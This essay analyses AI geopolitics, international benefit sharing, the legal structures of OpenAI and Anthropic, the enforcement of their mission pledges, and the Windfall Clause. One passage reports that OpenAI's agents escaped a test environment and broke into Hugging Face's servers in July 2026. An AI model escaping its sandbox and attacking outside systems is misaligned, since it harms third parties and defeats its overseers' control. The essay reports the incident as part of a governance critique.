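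The United States already has a lead, so anyone can check whether it is using the extra time for safety. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. They appeared to assume that a larger lead is always better. If so, the government will never decide it is far enough ahead to use its lead for safety, and in practice it is pursuing advantage for its own sake. Amodei does want to slow down, but he writes that the lead over authoritarian regimes limits how much democracies can.

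Existing estimates suggest that the United States has some room to slow AI development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it can do so because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories. Chinese researchers follow them through distillation, but also by reading American papers, copying methods that have already worked and, in some cases, using smuggled chips or stolen secrets. If American companies held back their models for six more months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

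These figures also matter for the fifth premise. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. By ChinaTalk's estimate, even stopping Chinese labs from following others' work entirely would produce a lead of only about 12 months, and nobody can stop people from reading published research. Tighter limits on chips could slow China further. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, so it has a commercial reason to believe that such limits work and should be stricter.

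In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner, rejects the whole strategy, which he considers contrary to American security interests whatever one's ethical views. He thinks a race to build AGI may end with nobody in control. If he is right, a larger lead doesn't help much, because the leader would lose control too. People who accept the argument for a democratic lead therefore need to believe that the leader will stop or slow down when its models become too dangerous. A government could show that it intends to do so by publishing how large a lead it considers sufficient and what safety work it would do with the time.

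### Why a leader might share

The sixth premise, that others will share in the gains, could hold even if the leading state acts only in its own interest. After the Second World War, the United States helped pay for Western Europe's recovery under the Marshall Plan, and gained allies and customers. A state that leads in AI could similarly offer medicines, money or access to its models, and in return ask other countries to adopt safety rules, keep dangerous models from terrorists, or continue supplying the parts that chip factories need.

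The Institute for Law & AI published one such plan, "Chips for Peace". The participating states would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that wouldn't benefit by default. They would also work together to stop outsiders from undermining these commitments. Sharing makes the plan more attractive to a country that would otherwise bear the costs of regulation and get little in return.

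Amodei's coalition of democracies would use both rewards and penalties to attract members. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They could also jointly approve AI-designed drugs and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, from the Journal of Political Risk, quotes an earlier essay in which he calls military superiority "the stick" and a share of the benefits "the carrot". He hopes that the entire world will eventually join. Until then, people in countries outside the coalition have no secure claim to the benefits, including children, who had no say in their government's foreign policy.

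Small offers may not be enough for the agreements that matter most. A country might accept some regulation in return for cheaper medicine, but it would want much more before giving up its own advanced AI programme. It could ask for a vote on how the leading country uses its strongest models. That would mean sharing power as well as benefits, which leading states are usually reluctant to do. The leader would also have to make its promise credible. It could put money in escrow, or proceed in stages so that the other side could restart its programme if the leader cheated. But if AI eventually made the leader so strong that nobody could punish it, neither safeguard would work, and a cautious country might refuse even a deal that was good for both sides.

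### When sharing becomes leverage

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, make the opposite complaint, that poorer countries may accept such deals and regret it. Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains internationally, beyond what markets would spread on their own. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that in the competition between the United States and China it can become another form of soft power, like foreign aid, and leave recipients dependent. They also note that earlier agreements have rarely shifted power. For example, poorer countries have given researchers access to pathogens and other genetic resources, but have usually not received a fair share of the resulting vaccines and drugs.

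Ukraine's experience with Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, shows that real help can still create dependence. Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* that the service became critical to Ukraine's defence. Because a private company provided it, people were unsure who decided when and where Ukrainians could use it.

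In an invented case, a rich country offers a poorer one a free medical AI service, provided that it doesn't use Chinese data centres. The service prevents 5,000 deaths a year. After four years, the poorer country votes against the rich country's wishes at the United Nations, and the rich country withdraws the service. The service has prevented 20,000 deaths, so someone who judges the offer by total benefit should welcome it. But during those four years the health ministry stopped training some of its own staff, so deaths may rise above their original level for a while. The donor's selfish motive did no harm while the service lasted, but it matters because it determines when the service ends.

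Better terms could reduce this risk. A model that the health ministry runs on its own computers is harder to take away than a service it reaches over the internet. A condition that protects everyone, such as security for dangerous models, is easier to justify than one that requires hospitals to buy from the donor's companies. Poorer countries can also bargain. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, could use its size to ask for better terms for itself and others. But they name four obstacles: governments treat AI as a security matter, there are no shared rules on openness and intellectual property, companies expect little profit in poor countries, and many of those countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use what they receive. Bargaining helps mainly with the lack of shared rules and the low expected profit. The choice of mechanism for sharing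 the gains depends partly on how much donor leverage the recipients are willing to accept.

### OpenAI's three lenses

Companies also have to take a position on national interest. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They look at AI development through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". The commercial lens favours competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The national lens concerns countries' need for the most capable systems for their security and competitiveness, and the human lens concerns a shared interest in developing superintelligence responsibly, with people still in control.

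OpenAI does not rank the three, but it says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Human control should therefore take priority when it conflicts with profit, and there is some evidence that it can. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

A conflict with national interest is a harder test. Suppose the American government tells OpenAI that China is three months from superintelligence and asks the company to go ahead before its safeguards are ready. OpenAI's closing commitment implies that it should refuse. But OpenAI also writes that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally", and it wants shared standards partly so that careful companies don't fall behind. It doesn't say what a careful company should do if a rival rejects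 them. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the commitment is unconditional. Under pressure, it could also decide that its safeguards were nearly good enough, and outsiders would find that hard to dispute.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes OpenAI's proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI would measure its capability thresholds mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The proposal gives governments no specific role and names nobody to verify compliance or punish a breach. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Under Amodei's proposal, published a few hours earlier, public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release.

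The word "people" leaves another gap. If a few American officials and executives controlled a superintelligence, people would be in control of it, but most of humanity would not. Elsewhere, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki oppose concentrating power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals", and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that Altman gave the UN Security Council a similar warning. In the November text, though, the protection against concentration is a competitive market in which many companies can succeed, and all of those companies could be American.

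OpenAI also doesn't say how the gains should be distributed. Suppose it has a safe model for designing antibiotics, under full human control, and the US government wants American hospitals to have exclusive use of it for two years. Under the commercial lens, OpenAI should sell the model everywhere, while under the national lens it may have reason to grant the government's request. Either choice is acceptable under the human lens, as OpenAI describes it, because people keep control of the model. A patient in Lagos would have to rely on OpenAI's older promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity.

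## Holding a company to a promise to benefit humanity

The patient in Lagos could not sue OpenAI over that promise. Whether anyone could depends largely on the company's legal form, which determines who appoints the directors, whose interests they must serve and who may sue them. AI companies have used four forms.

| Legal form | Example | What directors must serve | Who can act if the company abandons its mission |
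|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | The company and its stockholders | Stockholders, if they want to |
| Nonprofit with a capped-profit subsidiary | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit's charitable mission | The nonprofit's board and state attorneys general |
| Public benefit corporation | OpenAI since October 2025 | A balance of profit and public benefit | Stockholders with a large enough holding, and in OpenAI's case the nonprofit and two attorneys general |
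| Public benefit corporation with a trust | Anthropic | The same balance | Stockholders with a large enough holding, and the trustees |

An ordinary company's mission statement has almost no legal force. Alphabet's directors may spend money on benefiting humanity if they can connect it to the company's long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. The directors may also stop whenever they like. A charity's directors, however, must pursue its stated purpose and may not pay its profits to themselves. Members of the public usually can't sue a charity that neglects its purpose, so state attorneys general do it for them.

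### What Delaware requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of these corporations to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision and avoid choices that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve.

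Suppose Anthropic's directors must choose between releasing a model now, which would bring in $5 billion, and testing it for three more months. They could lawfully choose either one after reading the safety team's memo and discussing it for an afternoon, because the law permits them to put the mission first but doesn't require it. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a talk at Stanford, an Anthropic speaker presented this freedom as protection, saying that if the company didn't know whether "Claude 7" was safe enough, it could hold the model back with less risk of a shareholder lawsuit than a traditional corporation would face. The protection is smaller than it sounds, since courts also defer to ordinary directors who can give a business reason for a delay, such as avoiding a disaster.

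At least every two years, the company must also send its stockholders a statement about the benefit it has promoted. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then reports how the company did. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* objects that Delaware requires neither measurable standards nor an independent assessment, and that companies can keep the findings private. A board could choose the number of users as its standard and report success every time. Nevada is stricter, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. When Musk's company xAI incorporated there, it had to let an outsider assess its impact every year and publish a report.

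Delaware sets no measure of benefit partly because the same statute covers every kind of business, and no single measure would suit both a newspaper and an AI laboratory. The state could make each company set its own target and hire an outsider to check whether it was met. But a missed target would give stockholders something to sue over, and the statute's main purpose was to give directors more freedom to pursue goals other than profit.

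Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion worth. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough, so a modest charity could buy the shares it needs to sue. It would still have to prove that the board's choice was one no sensible person would approve. People whom the company's AI has harmed, or contractors whom it underpaid, can't sue under this provision unless they own enough shares.

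### OpenAI's changes of form and wording

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. According to an article in The Conversation by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, its original purpose was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free. Training large models cost far more than the lab could raise in donations, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn a limited return. Microsoft first invested $1 billion and could receive up to 100 times that amount.

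Legally, this was the strongest of the four forms. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and Microsoft had no seat on it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and on 22 November he returned as chief executive. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* concludes that OpenAI had been a "Microsoft satellite" since 2019, which seems too strong, since Microsoft didn't choose the board or start the crisis. But the directors couldn't use their legal power effectively, because the people they needed could take their work elsewhere.

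In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business without profit caps.

The wording of OpenAI's mission changed over the same years. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole", according to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, it changed the mission to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

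The scholar in The Conversation reads the removal of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI now gives profit priority over safety. The change could also have a more innocent explanation, since the new wording matches the 2018 Charter and OpenAI's website still describes safety as part of the mission. The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may matter more for enforcement, because an outsider could check that phrase against OpenAI's contracts but could not do the same for "benefits all of humanity". For example, a funding round that depended on removing the profit caps would be hard to reconcile with the deleted phrase.

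### What the attorneys general obtained

A charity can't simply hand its assets to investors, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring. They did so in October 2025, in return for 20 concessions by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The most important ones bear directly on enforcement:

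- In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission.
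- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

The Foundation received 26% of the company's stock, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but a special class of stock still lets it choose the whole board. The claim in The Conversation that the nonprofit in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control therefore confuses ownership with control. The size of the stake matters more for how much of the wealth reaches charity. For comparison, when the Californian health insurer Health Net became for-profit in 1992, regulators made it give 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation.

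Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had caused other delays. He said nobody had resisted. But the public doesn't know which models these were, or what worried the committee.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raises doubts about the committee's reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the platform's servers. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. The committee's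 members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions. Suppose a new training method makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Directors must ignore the savings if the company treats the choice as a safety decision, but they can weigh the savings against the risk if it treats the choice as ordinary engineering. The strongest duty in the agreement could therefore apply to very few decisions.

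The boards overlap almost completely, so most directors supervise themselves. In September, Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was still the only director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, had joined its board. If he stays off the company's board, OpenAI will have met that condition.

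The first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants it to cover the committee's budget and interventions, whether the Foundation would keep its powers after a stock-market listing, and the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first and help it instead. A yearly report could give the attorneys general evidence for action, but OpenAI writes it and decides what counts as progress.

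### The Foundation's pledges

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed and close to $200 billion by September 2026. In October 2025 the Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI, but did not say when it would spend the money. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports a second pledge, from March 2026, to grant $1 billion over the following year.

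The amounts that had clearly moved beyond a pledge were much smaller. The Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to community organisations in December 2025, about 0.16% of the $25 billion, and it had granted $7.6 million in all of 2024. At the start of October 2026, its home page described programmes on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society but gave no total for money paid out.

US law requires most private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, a foundation with $200 billion would pay out $10 billion a year, ten times the March pledge. Whether or not the rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation, it is a useful comparison. The Foundation could fairly reply that nearly all its wealth is stock in a company that isn't yet listed, and that it has only recently begun to hire people to make grants. But the $25 billion pledge has no deadline, so the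 Foundation could meet the $1 billion pledge and still take decades to pay the larger one without being late.

Even generous grants would be only partial evidence that a company is keeping its promise to benefit humanity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that it is equally important whether OpenAI's product itself serves humanity as its founders intended.

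### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, made the most direct attempt to enforce the mission. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. According to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he had lost control of the company.

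On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who immediately accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives August 2021 and August 2022 as the cut-off dates for those two claims. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury didn't accept this as a reason for the delay.

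The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a binding duty to remain a nonprofit, whether it broke such a duty, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves improperly. Two law professors testified for the defence that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports one argument from that testimony, that the arm had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. The judge didn't rule on that argument. The dismissal doesn't bind the two attorneys general, who weren't parties to the case. Musk said he would appeal.

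Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for enforcing a promise about the distant future. OpenAI changed in stages, each with a plausible explanation. By the time a donor is sure that the company has abandoned its mission, the deadline for suing over the first stages may have passed. Musk was also an unusual plaintiff because he owned a competing AI company, so OpenAI's lawyer could accuse him of trying to sabotage a rival. A plaintiff without that conflict of interest might not have been able to afford a three-week trial.

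### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, to protect its mission. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. They don't have to put the mission first. The trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so members of the public can't sue the trustees as an heir could sue the trustees of a family fortune.

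Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) describes an original plan under which trustees could choose a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. The company must also notify the trustees before taking steps that could significantly alter it. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change these arrangements.

Under the terms in Anthropic's IPO filings, the trustees hold a single Class T share, which earns nothing and which they can't sell. The trust elects three of the seven directors. Other stockholders elect another three, and the founders hold 51% of the votes for those three. The trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the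 founders are likely to control.

If the trust's three directors want to delay a model and the other three want to release it, the decision falls to the seventh director, whose selection the founders could have vetoed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a Class F share, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders leave, so until then it is better placed to advise the founders than to stop them.

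People who buy the shares will have no voice in how the company runs, according to the Los Angeles Times. That protects the mission from investors who want quick profits, but it also means shareholders couldn't vote the founders out for abandoning the mission.

Anthropic makes few promises to investors about putting the mission ahead of profit. Mowshowitz reads it as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. It also expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use its models to build better ones. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors have therefore been warned that the company's plan for staying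 competitive could move faster than its safety work. If that happens, the directors will decide what to do under Delaware's balancing duty.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has committed 5% or more of its shares to a fund for the public's benefit. These gifts could become very large, but their value rises with the share price, so they don't reduce the incentive to make money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the stock because of the company's legal duty to the public. Such a discount would be mild evidence that the duty has a real effect, since investors wouldn't worry about a mission they expected to cost nothing.

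### Whether the structure changes what companies do

Lévesque's study, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, compares the business structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. The three have different legal forms, and OpenAI has changed its form more than once, so she can compare the companies with each other and OpenAI before and after its changes. She concludes that all three start from the view that AI is too important to leave to corporate incentives, but that "they all ultimately move to the beat of the market".

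Lévesque attributes this to the cost of building AI, which keeps companies dependent on investors. Anthropic, for instance, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque adds that listing on a stock exchange will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit.

A comparison of three companies can't separate the effect of legal form from their other differences. The companies also compete for the same customers and chips, so they might behave alike even if legal form would matter with less competition. The claim that companies resolve every conflict in favour of money is probably too strong. OpenAI's committee delayed models, and Not For Private Gain notes that in August 2026 the company announced steps to slow its training after the Hugging Face attack. But a company might slow down after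 such an incident to protect its reputation, so these cases don't show that legal form made the difference.

Anthropic's better grades are only weak evidence that a company's structure improves its conduct. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas, partly because of its governance, but the governance grade is partly based on the structure itself. No company scored above a C+, and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. Between them, those four companies have every legal form in use today.

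The companies argue in their defence that a good structure gives careful directors room to act. Anthropic's speaker relied on this argument, and at the Musk trial OpenAI's experts made the related argument that commercial success had enriched the nonprofit. Both arguments may be right, but neither helps a member of the public when the directors stop being careful.

Lévesque sees more promise in tools that outside advocates could use, including shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. Securities law mainly punishes misleading statements. Shareholders could sue Anthropic over the resulting losses if it told investors it had completed safety tests it never ran, but they would have little to sue over if it honestly warned them that it might fail to benefit humanity and then failed. This gives a company an incentive to describe its mission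 accurately, but also to promise less.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI's committee is an early test of the idea, and its record so far suggests that such a law should also require the committee to have its own staff and access to incident reports.

Employees and journalists can act much faster than courts. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that their pressure works partly because companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. One of his examples is a draft federal law that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. It would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only by going to a single federal court, and each order would expire after 45 days. It would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Wiblin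 relies on a leaked text, and Anthropic supports other forms of regulation, but on his account a company with a public mission and independent trustees was trying to make outside enforcement harder.

### Questions for a company

Someone who wants to test a company's claim that it exists to benefit humanity could ask its board:

- Who, by name, can remove the directors or take them to court if they abandon the mission, and would those people lose money by doing so?
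- When did the mission last cost the company revenue, how much did it cost, and who made the decision?
- What result would the board accept as evidence that the company had failed to benefit humanity?
- Which decisions must directors make without considering profit, and who decides whether a particular decision is one of them?
- Can founders or investors change the rules that restrain them, and what majority would they need?
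- How much of the money that the company or its foundation has pledged has reached recipients, and by what date will the rest be paid?

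## Choosing a way to share the gains

A board that wanted to keep its promise to humanity would still have to decide what to share. Computing power, free accounts and cash would each have a different effect on a health ministry in Chad. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possibilities into three forms: resources for building AI, access to AI systems, and money.

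They also find three motives for sharing. Some people want faster growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, meaning they can develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit their own needs without undue outside control. Leading states may also share for strategic reasons, such as winning allies.

| What changes hands | Examples | Who could provide it | Motive it serves best |
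|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, cloud computing, training for engineers, datasets | Governments, cloud companies, foundations | Self-determination |
| Access to AI | Free or cheap apps, models that anyone can download | AI companies, or governments that subsidise them | Development, and leading states' market share |
| Money | Cash, grants, shares in AI companies | AI companies, governments that tax them, a global fund | Development |

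The same gift can serve one motive for sharing and work against another. Free chatbot accounts for every teacher in Malawi might improve exam results within a year but also leave the education ministry dependent on a foreign company. Training 200 Malawian engineers would do little for this year's pupils, but some of those engineers might later build something the ministry controls.

### Resources for building AI

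Computing power is the most flexible resource, because developers can use it to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an app. Governments could buy chips together and let approved researchers use them, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN. They could also pay for developers' time on commercial cloud services. Developers then don't have to buy expensive hardware, but the donor can cut off their access.

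Data can matter as much as chips. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* cites a 2026 Gates Foundation report in which leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. A Nigerian company with enough recorded Yoruba could close much of that gap, and it would have more reason to try than a foreign company that earns little in Nigeria.

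These resources are worth little on their own. A new data centre needs electricity, engineers and computing work to run, and engineers tend to move to where the jobs are. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A donor who funds training but not research posts may therefore be training people who will leave to work abroad.

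Sharing resources also carries the most risk. People could use the computing power to build weapons or run cyberattacks, and a country that was behind might decide it now had a chance of winning an AI race. Dennis and colleagues add that taking chips from leading developers could delay discoveries that would have helped the recipients too. The worry about delay is reasonable for a very large transfer but weak for the schemes proposed so far, which are tiny compared with private spending.

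The United Nations' proposed AI fund is one way to share the gains. It would help developing countries with skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". The UN AI Advisory Body recommended such a fund in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to News' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). The $3 billion is a target, and reaching it would depend on voluntary contributions from states and companies.

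Guterres pointed out that $3 billion is less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. It is also about 1.2% of the $258.7 billion that venture capitalists put into AI in 2025, according to Gulf News. Divided among 100 countries, it would come to $30 million each, less than half the $78 million that Dennis and colleagues give as the estimated cost of the computing used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. The fund could pay for a good training programme or a language dataset in each country, but not an independent AI industry.

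A smaller example is the United Arab Emirates' AI for Development initiative for Africa. At a meeting in New York in September 2026, officials, executives and donors discussed how the Emirates' computing capacity, research institutions and capital could support African-led projects. A white paper launched there argued that philanthropists should fund what investors neglect, including local-language data, independent evaluation and the staff who keep a system working after the pilot ends.

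### Access to AI systems

Giving people access to AI saves them the cost of building their own. AI companies can offer access through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), or publish a model for anyone to download. Governments can subsidise access, as donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries.

In January 2025 leading AI subscriptions cost the same everywhere. Dennis and colleagues calculated that ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. They doubted that companies would cut prices much in poorer places, since some were already losing money and users could pretend to be in a cheaper country. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper, more limited plan, ChatGPT Go. It launched the plan in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month (about $4.50) and extended it worldwide in January 2026, at $8 a month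 in the United States. Even at the Indian price, a year's subscription would cost someone on $1,145 a year, the upper limit for a low-income country, nearly 5% of their income.

OpenAI could do this for purely commercial reasons. Streaming services also charge less in poorer countries, because a small payment is better than none. This supports a general objection to benefit sharing, that much of it may be redundant. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, and that the price of using leading models through an API was falling. If companies will supply cheap chatbots anyway, a donor who subsidises them is mostly paying for what would have happened without the subsidy.

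The objection is much weaker where there are few paying customers. Small farmers gain from a good forecast of when the rains will start, but they can't pay much for one. AIM for Scale, a partnership between the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, helps governments send farmers AI weather forecasts. Donors could also make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. A company would then have a reason to build a Hausa-language tool for diagnosing crop disease before any farmer had paid for it.

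People also need an internet connection to benefit from free AI accounts. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and Dennis and colleagues cite a study of the region that found 47% of city residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Free accounts would therefore mostly reach people in cities. For people who are offline, a phone mast might do more good than an AI account, and it would carry other services too.

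A company that offers a model through an API can limit misuse or withdraw the model, but the same control lets the company or its government cut off a hospital that relies on it. A sensible compromise is to publish models that pose little danger, such as one that reads chest X-rays, and offer the most powerful general models only through an API. Poorer countries could then use some models independently, but they would still depend on the companies for the uses that may matter most.

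### Money

A family without electricity can't use a chatbot, but it can spend money on a solar panel or school fees. Because recipients can choose what to buy, they may value cash more than a gift of AI that costs the same. Cash also doesn't help anyone build a weapon as directly as a powerful model could. If competitors in an AI race can expect a share of the winner's profits, they have less to lose by falling behind and less reason to take risks. Sharing the technology can instead encourage risk-taking by bringing a lagging competitor close enough to try to win.

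Sharing money does less for self-determination, at least directly, and the people who give it up notice the loss at once. Governments could tax AI companies and raise their foreign aid without creating a new institution, but only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's value would rise with the companies' profits, so it could pay out the most if AI enriched the companies' owners while other people lost work.

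The OpenAI Foundation's March 2026 pledge to grant $1 billion within a year is among the largest recent transfers of AI money. But the Foundation decides who receives it, so a villager in Chad has no claim to any of it. The Windfall Clause is an attempt to replace that kind of discretion with a rule.

### How the Windfall Clause works

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extreme. They measured profits before income tax, as a share of gross world product, which is the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. This keeps the threshold sensible if the world economy grows. They suggested these rates as an illustration:

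| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away of the profits in that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its band. Suppose a company's profits equal 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes 1%, which is 0.009% of gross world product. On the remaining 1% it owes 20%, which is 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or a little over a tenth of the company's profits.

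O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, then earned enough to leave the bottom band. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. AI has since changed this. Gross world product was about $117 trillion in 2025, so the first threshold was about $117 billion and the second about $1.17 trillion.

| Company | Pre-tax profits | Amount above the first threshold | What it would owe |
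|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | About $159 billion | $42 billion | About $420 million |
| Nvidia, financial year to January 2026 | About $141 billion | $24 billion | About $240 million |

Neither Alphabet nor Nvidia has signed the clause, so neither owes anything. If both had, they would have paid about $660 million between them, or 8 cents for each person on Earth. Alphabet would have given up about 0.3% of its profits and Nvidia less than 0.2%. If Nvidia's profits doubled while the world economy stayed the same size, Nvidia would owe only about $1.65 billion. Alphabet would need to earn more than seven times as much before the 20% rate applied to any of its profits.

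O'Keefe and colleagues included the small payments deliberately, so that companies could get used to paying, and the organisation handling the money could learn to manage it, while the amounts were low. Early payments would also help to prove in court that a company had meant to be bound. But at these rates, the clause would share almost none of the fortunes AI companies are making now.

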